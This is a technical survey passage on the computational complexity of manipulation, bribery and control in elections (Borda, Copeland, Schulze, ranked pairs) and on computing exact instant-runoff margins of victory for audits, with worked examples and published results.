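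The pricing problem for Borda with arbitrary swap prices is hard because a hard scheduling problem reduces to it. In that problem, a single machine runs unit-time jobs, some of which must precede others, and the aim is to minimise the sum of each job's weight times its finishing time. The reduction turns the jobs into rivals and uses one type of voter, who ranks p last. Moving p or reversing two jobs whose order matters is prohibitively expensive, and all other swaps are free, so the ballots worth considering correspond exactly to the valid schedules. The best ballot puts rivals with large weights near the bottom, whereas the best schedule puts heavy jobs near the start, so the reduction sets each rival's weight to a constant minus the job's weight.

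When voters cannot be divided, a price just above the budget is enough to forbid a swap. In the continuous model, the briber could still pay for that swap in a tiny fraction of a voter. The forbidden swaps therefore need exponentially large prices, though these prices have only polynomially many digits.

For k-approval, Koutecký and colleagues give a reduction from the problem of finding a clique, a set of r vertices in a graph that are all joined to each other. Each vertex becomes a candidate, and swapping two candidates costs 1 if an edge joins them and nothing otherwise. Approving two neighbours together saves the cost of moving one past the other. The other weights cancel the differences between individual candidates, so the best ballot approves the set of candidates with the most edges between them. Swap bribery under k-approval is therefore not fixed-parameter tractable in k unless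 finding a clique is fixed-parameter tractable in r.

### Manipulators who mix ballots

The scheduling method of Xia and colleagues divides only the manipulators. It treats rivals as jobs and the positions below first in the ranking as machines. A job's size is the rival's lead over p, and a machine's speed is the number of points p gains on a rival ranked in that position.

Suppose four honest voters cast the Borda ballots a, p, b, c; b, a, p, c; c, b, a, p; and a, b, c, p. Then a leads p by 6 points, b leads p by 5 and c leads p by 1. If the coalition ranks p first, each unit of its weight cuts the lead of the candidate in second place by 1 point, third place by 2 and last place by 3. Even if a and b always take the last two places, their combined lead of 11 shrinks by only 5 per unit of weight, so the coalition needs a weight of at least 11/5 to erase it.

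The manipulators need a total weight of at least 11/5, which is enough if ballots ranking the candidates p, c, b, a get a weight of 8/5 and ballots ranking them p, c, a, b get 3/5. Two manipulators of weight 1 therefore fail. Three can succeed if two of them vote p, c, b, a and the third votes p, c, a, b.

If the two manipulators instead have weights 1 and 6/5, their total weight is exactly enough, but the heavier one would have to split its weight equally between the two ballots. Xia and colleagues let this manipulator cast only p, c, b, a, and add a manipulator of weight 3/5 who casts p, c, a, b. A schedule needs at most m − 2 changes, so the method adds at most m − 2 manipulators.

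With m candidates, some scoring rules require m − 2 more manipulators when votes must be whole than when they can be divided. In one example with four candidates, the rule gives 23, 23, 22 and 0 points for the four places, and three rivals each lead p by 8 points. One manipulator with a divisible vote succeeds by always ranking p first and placing each rival second, third and last a third of the time each, which closes 23/3 + 1/3 = 8 points. If two manipulators cast whole votes, some rival is never last and loses at most 2 points of its lead, so the coalition needs three. The general version of this example gives the m − 2 gap, whereas under Borda the greedy method Reverse never needs more than one extra manipulator.

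Under k-approval, a coalition is no weaker when its manipulators can't be divided. Each manipulator approves p and leaves out m − k rivals, so p gains one point on each of those rivals, and the coalition can always leave out the rivals who are furthest ahead. *High-Multiplicity Election Problems* (2016) uses the same link to scheduling for whole manipulators. According to the paper, manipulation is easy for every scoring rule with a fixed number of different point values. Borda doesn't meet this condition because each place has its own value.

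### Rounding a configuration program for Borda

A coalition cannot always recruit an extra member, so Keller, Hassidim and Hazon, in *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in Scoring Rules*, keep the number of manipulators n fixed and try to make p's margin over the strongest rival as large as possible. They prove that under Borda, if the manipulators could make p win by a margin of order n√(m log m) points, the method almost certainly finds ballots that make p win, though perhaps by less.

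Reverse has no such guarantee when the coalition is fixed. Suppose there are three manipulators and 99 rivals with equal scores. After two ballots from Reverse, the rivals are tied again, and the third ballot leaves one of them with 196 points from the coalition. A better division of the points gives no rival more than 163. Reverse therefore fails in elections that p could win by 33 points. In general, the new guarantee is stronger when n is small compared with √(m / log m).

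The section on Borda showed that the ordinary relaxation can share the points equally among the rivals when no real ballots can. Keller and colleagues therefore use a configuration program. It has one variable for each rival and each combination of n point values, one from each of the n manipulators, that keeps the rival's final score at or below a limit T. The variables for each rival add up to 1, and each point value is used n times in all. A search finds the smallest feasible T. With one manipulator, T must be large enough for some rival to receive the points for second place, so the program avoids this equal division.

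The pricing problem is to choose n point values for one rival that have the largest total weight and add up to no more than the points the rival may receive. This is a knapsack problem with small numbers, so dynamic programming solves it quickly.

The method then picks one combination for each rival at random, using the fractions as probabilities. No rival exceeds T, but the coalition may now give out some point values too often and others too rarely. To fix this, the method lists all the assigned values from largest to smallest, changes the first n to the highest value, the next n to the second highest, and so on. Because the rivals' combinations are chosen independently, the errors largely cancel out, and with high probability no value moves up by more than about √(m log m) places. Each rival therefore gains at most about n√(m log m) points. The matching argument from the Borda section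 turns the result into real ballots.

In one of their examples, two honest voters cast the ballots e, a, c, b, d, p and d, b, c, e, a, p, and there are two manipulators. If both rank p first, p finishes on 10 points. Reverse leaves e on 11, and Average Fit, the best heuristic in the tests by Davies and colleagues, leaves one rival on 12. The configuration program is feasible at T = 10. Since e already has 7 points, it can receive at most 3, and the program's solution gives e 3 + 0 with a share of about 0.7 and 2 + 1 with a share of about 0.3. After rounding, no rival has more than 10 points. The ballots p, d, b, c, a, e and p, a, e, c, b, d achieve this.

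Keller, Hassidim and Hazon (2017), in *New Approximation for Borda Coalitional Manipulation*, tested their method on random elections with coalitions of at most about √m members and twice as many honest voters. In the vast majority of cases, rounding didn't raise the highest rival's score above the fractional T. No real ballots can do better than the fractional program, so the ballots in these cases were optimal. In the remaining cases, the method did at least as well as Average Fit. The experiments covered only eight elections for each combination of sizes.

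### Large random electorates

Allowing fractions of voters matters less as elections grow. Pritchard and Wilson's *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* studies how many voters must vote insincerely to change the result when each voter's sincere ranking is drawn independently at random. Its integer program has variables for the number of manipulators with each sincere ranking and the number who cast each insincere ballot.

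In a random election with N voters and m candidates, the candidates' scores differ by only about √N, while about N/m! voters hold each ranking. The coalition therefore almost never runs out of suitable voters, so Pritchard and Wilson drop the limits on how many it can recruit. They also drop the requirement that these numbers be whole, and prove that this changes the minimum coalition size by at most a constant that depends on the rule. Under Borda, the constant is 24 voters with three candidates and 320 with five.

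They then show that the coalition need only consider the runner-up b and recruit voters who rank b directly above the winner a. This leaves two constraints, that b must catch a and that b must reach the average score, so the dual of this program has two variables regardless of the number of candidates.

Under Borda, a recruit who ranks b in place i and a in place i + 1 can move b up i − 1 places and a down m − i − 1 places. This reduces a's lead over b by m − 2 points for every i, so the coalition needs about (a's lead over b) / (m − 2) voters. Under k-approval with k at most m − 2, each recruit reduces the lead by one point, so the coalition is about as large as the lead. Under veto, the coalition is also about as large as the lead if the runner-up's score is at least average. If the runner-up's score is below average, no coalition can succeed under veto, and this happens in about half of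 large random elections with three candidates.

For a million voters and three candidates, these formulas give an average coalition of about 850 voters under Borda and 490 under plurality. With five candidates, the averages are about 350 for Borda, 300 for plurality and 370 for 2-approval. The possible rounding error under Borda with five candidates is 320 voters, nearly as large as the average coalition, so the proof's bound is of little use for an electorate of this size, although the actual error is probably much smaller.

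The approximation also depends on the ballots being random. If the winner's lead is a fixed share of the electorate, a coalition can run out of voters who rank b directly above a, so the limits on the number of recruits matter again.

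## Rules decided by pairwise contests: Copeland, Schulze and ranked pairs

Under scoring rules, a candidate's score depends only on its position on each ballot. Many other rules compare candidates two at a time. The *margin* D(c, d) is the number of voters who rank c above d minus the number who rank d above c, so D(d, c) = −D(c, d). Candidate c beats d if D(c, d) is positive.

Suppose four honest voters rank the candidates a, b, p and three rank them b, p, a. Then a beats both b and p by 1, and b beats p by 7. Three well-known rules pick a winner from such margins:

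- *Copeland*: each candidate gets 1 point for every rival it beats and α points for every tie, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The highest total wins. The usual version has α = ½, and the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull proposed the version with α = 1 in the thirteenth century.
- *Schulze*: a path from c to d is a chain of contests that leads from c to d, and its strength is the smallest margin along it. Candidate c wins if, for every rival d, the strongest path from c to d is at least as strong as the strongest path from d to c.
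- *Ranked pairs*: go through the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest. Place the winner of each pair above the loser in a final ranking, unless earlier pairs have already settled their order. The candidate at the top wins, and a fixed order settles ties between pairs.

All three rules elect any candidate who beats every rival, as a does in the example. They can disagree when there is a cycle, such as p beating a, a beating b and b beating p. Under Copeland, the three candidates tie on 1 point each. Schulze and ranked pairs in effect ignore the smallest margin, so p wins if b's margin over p is the smallest.

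*Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues, 2024) lists the Wikimedia Foundation and Debian among the users of Schulze and notes that ranked pairs is rarely used.

### Why one list of inequalities is not enough

Under a scoring rule, the preferred candidate p wins if the votes satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A single list is not enough for Copeland, because p can win through different combinations of pairwise results.

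In an election with five voters, one votes p > a > b, two vote a > b > p and two vote b > p > a. Then p beats a by 3 to 2, a beats b by 3 to 2, and b beats p by 4 to 1, so all three tie under Copeland. Swapping a and b on every ballot gives a second election in which all three tie. But when the two elections are combined, a and b each beat p by 6 to 4, and p gets no points.

Doubling both five-voter elections doesn't change who beats whom. If a list of linear inequalities in the ballot counts held for both doubled elections, it would also hold for the point halfway between them. That point is the ten-voter election, in which p loses.

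### Trying every pattern of results

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, loop over every possible pattern of pairwise results. Each pair of candidates has three possible results (a win for either one or a tie), so m candidates have 3^(m(m−1)/2) patterns, which is 27 for three candidates, 729 for four and 59,049 for five. For each pattern, the algorithm computes the Copeland scores and, if the preferred candidate p wins, solves an integer program to check whether the attack can produce that pattern. With three candidates and α = ½, p wins or ties for first place in 12 of the 27 patterns.

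In the seven-voter example, suppose a coalition wants p to win. All its members can rank p first, because moving p up a ballot never hurts p under any of the three rules. Let x of them vote p, a, b and y vote p, b, a. The margins become

- D(p, a) = x + y − 1
- D(a, b) = 1 + x − y
- D(b, p) = 7 − x − y.

For the pattern in which p beats a, a beats b and b beats p, each margin must be at least 1:

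- x + y − 1 ≥ 1
- 1 + x − y ≥ 1
- 7 − x − y ≥ 1.

These simplify to 2 ≤ x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ y. Two manipulators are therefore enough if at least one of them puts a in second place. If both put b second, b beats everyone. A single manipulator can only make p tie with a, while b still beats p, and p doesn't win in any pattern with those two results.

A coalition of eight would violate the third constraint, because p would then beat b. The loop instead finds its solution under the pattern in which p beats both rivals.

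When every manipulator ranks p first, the size of the coalition determines the results of all of p's contests. Only the contests between rivals remain undecided, and these have 27 possible combinations of wins, losses and ties with four candidates and 729 with five.

### Control under Copeland

Faliszewski and colleagues designed the loop for control, in which an organiser tries to make a favourite win by adding, deleting or partitioning candidates or voters. They had proved that every standard version of this problem is NP-hard when α = ½. All of these versions are fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of candidates.

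For adding or deleting voters, the program has one variable for each ballot type, as in the section on bribery, and the loop is the same as for manipulators. For partitioning, the organiser splits the electorate into two groups, each group holds a first round, and everyone votes in a final between the winners. The loop runs over pairs of patterns, one for each group, so there are 531,441 combinations for four candidates. Each combination determines who reaches the final, so the algorithm can compute the final's winner before solving any program. If that winner is p, the algorithm solves an integer program to check whether some split of the voters produces both patterns.

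The published constraints for a win by c over d mistakenly allow a tie, because they require only that at least as many voters prefer c as prefer d. Suppose p ties with both a and b, and a beats b. These results satisfy the constraints for the pattern in which p beats both rivals and a beats b, but with α = ½ the winner is a. Requiring at least one more voter to prefer c than d corrects this.

The organiser can have aims other than a win for p, because the loop can keep any set of patterns that a fast test recognises, such as those in which no two candidates have the same score or those that put the candidates in a chosen order. Voters may also have circular preferences, as Llull allowed. A voter can then decide each pair separately, which gives 1,024 ballot types for five candidates instead of 120.

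### Schulze and ranked pairs: comparing margins

The Schulze winner depends on the sizes of the pairwise margins, not just on who beats whom. If two manipulators both vote p, a, b in the example, then p beats a by 1, a beats b by 3 and b beats p by 5. Copeland gives a three-way tie, but Schulze elects a, because a's only defeat, to p, has the smallest margin.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues loop over *certification frameworks*, which are lists of comparisons between margins that are just detailed enough to prove who wins. Looping over all possible margins would also provide enough information, but their number grows with the electorate. With 1,000 voters, a single margin can take 1,001 values.

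For Schulze, proving that p wins requires two things for every rival d:

- a strong path from p to d
- on every path from d back to p, a weak link, meaning a contest whose margin is no larger than any margin on the strong path.

For a losing candidate, the framework specifies a rival that eliminates it, a strong path from that rival to the candidate, and weak links that are strictly smaller than any link on that path.

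In the three-candidate cycle, p's strong path to a is the direct one, and its strong path to b goes through a. Using b's win over p as a weak link wherever possible gives these constraints:

- D(b, p) ≤ D(p, a) and D(b, p) ≤ D(a, b)
- D(b, a) ≤ D(p, a) and D(b, a) ≤ D(a, b)
- D(a, p) ≤ D(p, a).

With the coalition's votes, the first line becomes x + y ≥ 4 and x ≥ 3. The other two lines add only y ≤ x + 1 and x + y ≥ 1. The smallest successful coalition therefore has four members, at least three of whom rank a second, whereas two members are enough under Copeland.

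For ranked pairs, the framework describes the count step by step, fixing the result of each contest, which pair comes next, and whether earlier steps have already settled that pair. In one possible count where p wins in the cycle, a goes above b, then p goes above a, and the count skips the contest between b and p. The constraints are D(a, b) ≥ D(p, a) and D(p, a) ≥ D(b, p). Where the tie-breaking order would put the other pair first, the right-hand side needs an extra 1.

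If four manipulators vote p, a, b, then a beats b by 5, p beats a by 3 and b beats p by 3. The manipulators succeed if the tie-breaking rule places the contest between a and p ahead of the one between b and p. Otherwise they need a fifth member, which changes the margins to 6, 4 and 2, respectively.

### How many cases there are

The number of frameworks, or ways to choose the strong paths and weak links that would prove p a Schulze winner, depends only on the number of candidates. It grows from 16 with three candidates to 5.8 million with four.

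Hemaspaandra and colleagues also describe a simpler structure, a table that records for every two margins whether the first is larger, smaller or equal. They bound the number of tables by 3^(q(q−1)/2), where q = m(m − 1) is the number of ordered pairs of candidates. Most of these tables are impossible, for example because they make a first margin larger than a second, the second larger than a third, and the third larger than the first. The programs for such tables have no solution, so they do no harm except to waste time. Counting only the possible ones gives a far smaller number:

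| Candidates | Copeland patterns | Tables comparing all margins | Possible tables | Ranked-pairs accounts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 14 million | 147 | 162 |
| 4 | 729 | 3 × 10³¹ | 423,857 | 524,880 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 4 × 10⁹⁰ | 148 billion | 214 billion |

The last column multiplies the number of result patterns by the number of orders in which the pairs could come up.

### Which attacks the loop covers

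The comparisons between margins are the same for every attack, and only the formula for a margin changes. When an organiser adds voters, for example, D(a, b) is the number of original and added voters who rank a above b, minus the number who rank b above a, which is linear in the variables. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use the method for bribery and for adding, deleting and partitioning voters, under both Schulze and ranked pairs. It works whether the aim is to elect p or to stop p from winning, and whether or not a shared victory counts as a win.

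Manipulation under ranked pairs can be treated as a form of adding voters. For a coalition of n, the pool of available voters contains n copies of every possible ballot, and the organiser must add exactly n of them. Manipulation under Schulze needs no integer program, because Gaspers and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for any number of candidates. When a shared victory counts as a success, the manipulators can all cast the same ballot, as in the example, where all four vote p, a, b. When an organiser adds or removes candidates, it is enough to try every set of candidates.

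These results weaken an argument for ranked pairs. David Parkes and Lirong Xia suggested adopting the rule partly because every attack they studied is NP-hard under it, whereas Schulze is easy to manipulate. Hemaspaandra and colleagues reply that the resistance of both rules is fragile because it disappears when there are few candidates.

Adding candidates under Schulze remains hard even when only a few may be added. It is W[2]-hard when the parameter is the number of candidates the organiser may add. The proof reduces from *Hitting Set*, the problem of choosing k elements so that every set in a list contains at least one of them. Each set is represented by a candidate who beats p, the candidate the organiser wants to win, by 2. The organiser can add candidates who represent elements. Each element candidate loses to p by 2 and beats by 2 every set that contains it, and all other contests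 are ties. Adding an element gives p a path of strength 2 to each set that contains it, so p wins exactly when the chosen elements hit every set.

Weights also limit the method. Under ranked pairs, weighted manipulation is NP-complete for any fixed number of candidates of five or more. With four or fewer, the problem is easy because the manipulators can all cast the same ballot.

### Mixing several attacks

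An organiser might persuade a strong rival to withdraw, bring new voters to the polls and bribe a few others. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) gives a condition under which a single method handles any such mixture. For every set of candidates and every candidate c, an algorithm must be able to write out, in time polynomial in m!, a list of linear inequalities in the ballot counts that holds exactly when c wins.

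The method goes through every set of candidates that includes p and that the organiser can reach within the limits on adding and deleting candidates. With five candidates in total, including those who could be added, there are at most 16 such sets. For each set, the program extends the one for bribery, in which z(r, s) voters with ballot r end up casting ballot s. Let n_r be the number of voters who start with ballot r, and let u_r and v_r be the numbers of such voters whom the organiser adds and deletes. The main constraints are:

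- for every ballot r, the z(r, s) over all s add up to n_r + u_r − v_r;
- u_r is at most the number of voters with ballot r who could be added, and v_r is at most n_r;
- the total numbers of additions, deletions and bribes stay within their limits;
- the inequalities for a win by p hold for the final counts.

The number of variables depends only on the number of candidates, so Lenstra's theorem makes the whole problem fixed-parameter tractable.

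Plurality, veto, Borda and the other scoring rules meet the condition, as does Dodgson's rule. Faliszewski and colleagues write that it is unclear whether Copeland and Kemeny meet it. The ten-voter election above shows that Copeland does not when a shared victory counts as a win, because no such list exists.

A rule can also qualify if a bounded number of lists of linear inequalities together cover all the ways to win. Under maximin, for example, a candidate's score is the number of voters who support it in its worst contest. After the algorithm guesses each candidate's worst opponent, every score is a linear expression, and further inequalities check the guesses. There are 81 combinations of guesses for four candidates and 1,024 for five. Copeland and Kemeny qualify in the same way. So do Schulze and ranked pairs, because each certification framework is a list of linear inequalities in the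 ballot counts.

*Election Attacks with Few Candidates* (Yang, 2014) covers many rules at once using *generalized scoring rules*, which Xia and Conitzer introduced. Under such a rule, each ballot contributes a fixed list of numbers, and the winner depends only on which totals are larger than others. For Copeland, the list can record, for every ordered pair of candidates, whether the voter prefers the first to the second. The algorithm solves one integer program for each possible outcome of comparing the totals.

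Yang applies this to manipulation, bribery and all 22 standard types of control. His list of rules includes all scoring rules, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs, Bucklin, Nanson's and Baldwin's rules, and instant runoff. The next section handles instant runoff with a search over elimination orders. Young's rule is not a generalized scoring rule. Yang's version of Bucklin needs a small correction because it must compare totals with half the number of voters, which is not one of the totals. Adding an entry worth ½ on every ballot creates that total.

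### Can anyone use these programs?

The question matters because elections with few candidates are fairly common. Yang reports that 5 of the 14 real data sets in the PrefLib collection had fewer than ten candidates.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues say that the constant in their running time is so large that the method "does not provide an algorithm for practical use". Faliszewski and colleagues say much the same about mixed attacks and recommend designing a separate algorithm for each problem. They see the main value of their result as ruling out a proof that the problem is hard when there are few candidates. Knop and colleagues recount that Bredereck and others had raised the same concern about results based on Lenstra's theorem generally.

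The n-fold programs in the section on bribery improve the guarantee for Copeland but still require a loop. *Combinatorial n-fold Integer Programming and Applications* (2017) gives an algorithm that loops over up to 3^(m²) scenarios in which the favourite wins and solves one n-fold program for each. The paper does not cover Schulze or ranked pairs, whose winners depend on more than who beats whom.

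For Copeland, a single integer program can also replace the loop if it has extra variables, like the switches for pessimistic ties in the section on fair shortlists. For each pair c and d, let w(c, d), w(d, c) and t(c, d) be 0 or 1 and add up to 1. With M larger than the number of voters, the constraints are

- D(c, d) ≥ 1 − M · (1 − w(c, d)), and the same with c and d exchanged
- −M · (1 − t(c, d)) ≤ D(c, d) ≤ M · (1 − t(c, d)).

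Each candidate's score is the sum of its w variables plus α times the sum of its t variables, and p must score at least as high as every rival. With five candidates and a coalition that ranks p first, the program has 24 variables for ballots and 18 for the six contests between rivals. The number of variables still depends only on m, so Lenstra's theorem applies.

A solver that branches on these switches can discard many patterns at once, which the loop cannot do. But the linear relaxation is weak. If a switch is ½, the constraint on that contest requires only a margin above −M/2, which most elections satisfy, so the solver may have to fix most of the switches before it can rule out a branch.

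## The fewest ballots that change an instant-runoff result

Under instant runoff, the winner depends on the order in which candidates are eliminated, so an algorithm can loop over elimination orders as the one for Copeland loops over patterns of pairwise results. In each round, every ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining candidate, and the candidate with the fewest ballots is eliminated. A ballot that ranks no remaining candidate is *exhausted* and no longer counts. The last remaining candidate wins.

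The margin of victory is the fewest ballots that must change for a different candidate to win. Under plurality, it is half the gap between the top two candidates, rounded up. The *last-round margin* applies the same formula to the final two candidates in an instant-runoff count. Many jurisdictions use it to decide whether to hold a recount, but it can be far larger than the true margin of victory.

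### Why the last round misleads

Magrino, Rivest and Shen (2011), in *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections*, published the first practical method for finding the exact margin. (IRV stands for instant-runoff voting.) Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, improved it, and illustrate the problem with 86 ballots:

| Ballot | Voters |
|---|---|
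| A, C, B, D | 40 |
| B, C, A, D | 21 |
| C, A, B, D | 10 |
| C, A, D | 10 |
| D, B, C, A | 5 |

The count takes three rounds:

| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 21 | 26 | 26 |
| C | 20 | 20 | – |
| D | 5 | – | – |

A beats B by 34 ballots in the last round, so the last-round margin is 17, but the true margin is 3. If three of D's five voters change their ballots to D, C, then B and C each have 23 ballots when D drops out. If the tie goes against B, all 23 of B's ballots pass to C, who beats A by 46 to 40.

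Blom and colleagues let the attacker decide ties, as Magrino and colleagues did. If ties went against the attacker, the attacker would need a fourth ballot here. This convention can make the margin slightly too low but never too high.

The smallest attack in this example takes no votes from A, who loses because a different opponent reaches the final. Methods that focus on the winner therefore miss it. In 2011, David Cary proposed an upper bound based on the fewest ballot changes needed to eliminate the winner in each round. In round 2, this takes 12 changes. Moving two of A's ballots to B and ten to C leaves A and B with 28 each and C with 30. This bound is tighter than 17 but still four times the true margin.

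The same thing happened in a real election, the 2011 contest for the New South Wales state seat of Balmain. The Greens beat the Liberals by 19,141 votes to 16,664 in the last round, for a last-round margin of 1,239. But in the previous round, the Greens had 14,584 votes and Labor had 13,809. If 388 Green ballots had gone to Labor, the Greens would have been eliminated by one vote, so the true margin is at most 388.

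### A program for one elimination order

As under Copeland, no single list of linear inequalities describes a win for C, but one list is enough once the whole elimination order is fixed. The program uses counts of ballots leaving and joining each ranking, as in the section on bribery. For each ranking r, let N_r be the number of ballots cast with that ranking, m_r the number of those that change to something else, and q_r the number of other ballots that change to r. The new count is y_r = N_r + q_r − m_r. The program is to

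- minimise the sum of all the q_r
- subject to: the q_r and the m_r have the same total, so that the number of ballots stays the same;
- m_r is between 0 and N_r, and q_r is not negative;
- in every round, the candidate who is due to drop out has no more ballots than any other candidate still standing.

A candidate's tally in a round is the sum of y_r over all rankings that place the candidate first among those remaining. With m candidates, the last condition gives m(m − 1)/2 inequalities. For the elimination order D, B, A, C, there are six: D must not have more ballots than A, B or C in round 1, B must not have more than A or C in round 2, and A must not have more than C in round 3. The original ballots violate only the inequality between B and C in round 2, where B has 26 ballots and C has 20. Changing one ballot can narrow this gap by at most 2, so this order requires at least three changes,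 and three are enough.

The program can use variables for classes of equivalent rankings instead of individual rankings. Magrino and colleagues treat two rankings as equivalent if they count for the same candidate in every round. Under the elimination order D, B, A, C, for example, the ballots B, D, C and B, C are equivalent because both count for B until B is eliminated and then for C, since D is already out. Each class corresponds to a non-empty set of candidates listed in elimination order, so there are 2^m − 1 classes for m candidates. Four candidates give 15 classes instead of 64 rankings, including incomplete ones, and ten candidates give 1,023 instead of 9,864,100.

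Blom and colleagues solve only the linear relaxation of this program. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) illustrates the effect with an election that has 55 ballots for a alone, 25 for c then a, 41 for b then c, and 15 for c alone. Candidate a wins with a last-round margin of 20, but changing one of b's ballots to c makes c the winner. Making b win takes more changes. The elimination order that needs the fewest is a, c, b, which requires a to start with no more ballots than b or c. The first-round tallies are 55, 41 and 40, and the relaxation moves 9⅔ ballots away from a, leaving all three candidates on 45⅓. Rounding up gives the correct answer of 10, since moving five ballots from a to b and five from a to c leaves a and c on 45 and b on 46.

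The relaxation's value, rounded up, is always a lower bound, which is enough when the search is working with incomplete orders. For a complete order, Blom and colleagues treat the value as exact. If the true minimum in whole ballots were higher, the reported margin would be slightly too small, which is the safer mistake in an audit. The number of candidates limits the possible error, which does not grow with the number of ballots.

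### Building orders from the last survivor

Solving one program for every order is feasible with four candidates, where 18 of the 24 orders elect someone other than A, but with 18 candidates there are 6.4 quadrillion orders. Lirong Xia proved in 2012 that computing the margin is NP-hard, so some search is probably unavoidable, and a practical algorithm has to skip as much of it as possible.

Magrino and colleagues build the elimination orders backwards, starting with each possible new winner and adding the candidate eliminated last, then the one before that, and so on. This works well because an instant-runoff tally depends only on which candidates remain, not on the order in which the others were eliminated. Removing all the other candidates from the ballots therefore gives the correct tallies for the final rounds.

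They can then solve the program for an incomplete order as if only its candidates had stood. If k changes produce a complete order that ends with these candidates, crossing the others off every ballot leaves at most k ballots that differ from the originals, and the final rounds stay the same. The incomplete order therefore needs at most k changes, so the minimum number of changes for it is a lower bound for every complete order that ends the same way.

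This gives a branch-and-bound search. The last-round margin is the first upper bound, because an attacker can always reverse the result of the final round. At each step, the algorithm picks the incomplete order with the smallest lower bound, extends it in every possible way, and discards any order that cannot beat the best attack found so far.

The weakness is that the bounds start very low. With only one candidate left, no changes are necessary, so every order of length one has a bound of 0. In the example, the orders ending in "B drops out, then C wins" also get 0, because C beats B by 60 to 26 when nobody else is standing. The program does not account for A, the strongest candidate, having to drop out earlier.

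Blom and colleagues use this fact in a second bound. Let e be a candidate outside the incomplete order and c one inside it, so that e has to drop out while c is still standing. When e drops out,

- e has at least all of its first-preference ballots;
- c has at most the ballots that rank c above e and above every other candidate in the incomplete order.

If the first number exceeds the second by g, at least g/2 ballots must change, because each change closes the gap by at most 2. The bound is the largest g/2 over all pairs of e and c, rounded up, and computing it requires only counting.

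For B to win in the example, A must drop out before B. A has 40 first preferences, and only 26 ballots rank B above A, so at least seven ballots must change. For D to win, A must drop out before D, but only five ballots rank D above A, so at least 18 must change. (The 2015 paper gives this bound as 8, but its own formula gives 18.) Since the last-round margin is 17, the search can immediately discard all six orders in which D wins.

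| End of the order | Bound from the 2011 program | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 18 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 0 | 1 |
| B, C | 0 | 10 |
| D, C | 0 | 18 |
| D, A, C | 0 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 1 |
| D, B, A, C | 3 | complete order |

The last candidate in each row is the winner. The search goes from (C) to (A, C), then to (B, A, C), and finally to the complete order (D, B, A, C), which needs three changes. All other orders need at least seven, so the margin is three. The search evaluates nine orders and solves five linear programs, compared with 23 orders and 20 programs when it uses the 2011 bounds alone.

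The algorithm uses the larger of the linear program's bound and the new bound, since either can be better. The linear program accounts for how the final candidates drop out, while the new bound accounts for how they became the final candidates. For the order B, A, C, the linear program gives the better bound because C has to overtake B. In the 2016 version of *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, Blom, Teague and colleagues save more time by solving the linear program only for orders that the search is about to extend.

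### Results on real elections

Magrino and colleagues computed the margins of 24 of 25 American instant-runoff elections, each in at most several hundred seconds. Their program had not finished after 12 hours on the remaining one, the 2007 San Francisco mayoral election, which had 18 candidates. The new algorithm solved each of the 25 in less than two seconds.

The 2016 version covers 29 American elections and gives both methods up to 72 hours. These are some of the results:

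| Election | Candidates | Last-round margin | True margin | Time, 2011 method | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce County assessor, 2008 | 7 | 3,650 | 1,111 | 0.1 s | 0.009 s |
| Oakland council, district 3, 2012 | 7 | 684 | 386 | 0.1 s | 0.008 s |
| Aspen council, 2009 | 11 | 162 | 35 | 65 s | 1.0 s |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 11 | 1,013 | 1,013 | 91 s | 0.02 s |
| Oakland mayor, 2014 | 17 | 10,201 | 10,201 | over 72 hours | 5.1 s |
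| San Francisco mayor, 2007 | 18 | 50,837 | 50,837 | over 72 hours | 1.3 s |
| Minneapolis mayor, 2013 | 36 | 6,949 | 6,949 | over 72 hours | 1.2 s |

The first three are the only elections of the 29 in which the last-round margin was wrong. In the others, the search started with the right answer and only had to rule out anything smaller, which strong bounds can do very early. In Minneapolis the search solved two linear programs, so it never got beyond orders with a few candidates, whereas a complete order of 36 candidates would have had about 69 billion classes of ballots. Aspen had far fewer candidates and only 2,544 ballots, but it took 224 programs because the search had to find an attack that changed far fewer ballots than the last-round margin.

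A tighter bound doesn't always reduce the total computing time. A simpler version of the new bound compares c only with e and ignores the other candidates in the incomplete order. With it, the San Francisco election takes 970 linear programs instead of 94, but slightly less time overall (1.14 seconds instead of 1.30).

Blom and colleagues also computed the margins for all 93 seats in the 2015 New South Wales election, taking at most 0.04 seconds per seat. The 2011 method took up to six minutes. They then tested both algorithms on 261 data sets from the PrefLib collection that could be treated as elections. With a 30-minute limit, the new algorithm failed on ten and the older one on 30. In seven of the ten failures, the new algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the margin were at most nine votes apart, but in the other three the gap was between 22 and 789 votes. The new algorithm was therefore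 fast on most of the public elections they could obtain, but it is not guaranteed to be fast on others.

### One number for attackers and auditors

The margin of victory is the solution to a bribery problem in which every voter charges 1 and the briber wants anyone but the current winner to win. If the answer is k, the integer program gives an attacker a list of k ballots whose alteration changes the winner. It also shows an auditor that errors in fewer than k ballots, whether from fraud, a faulty scanner or careless counting, cannot have changed the winner.

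If the search stops early, an attacker can use the upper bound, which comes with an actual attack, while an auditor can use the lower bound, which guarantees that no attack with fewer ballots can change the result, even if nobody knows the best attack. *Risk-limiting Audits and Nonplurality Elections* (Sarwate, Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) uses bounds of both kinds that are quick to compute. Its lower bound equaled the true margin in 18 of the 31 elections where the true margin was known.

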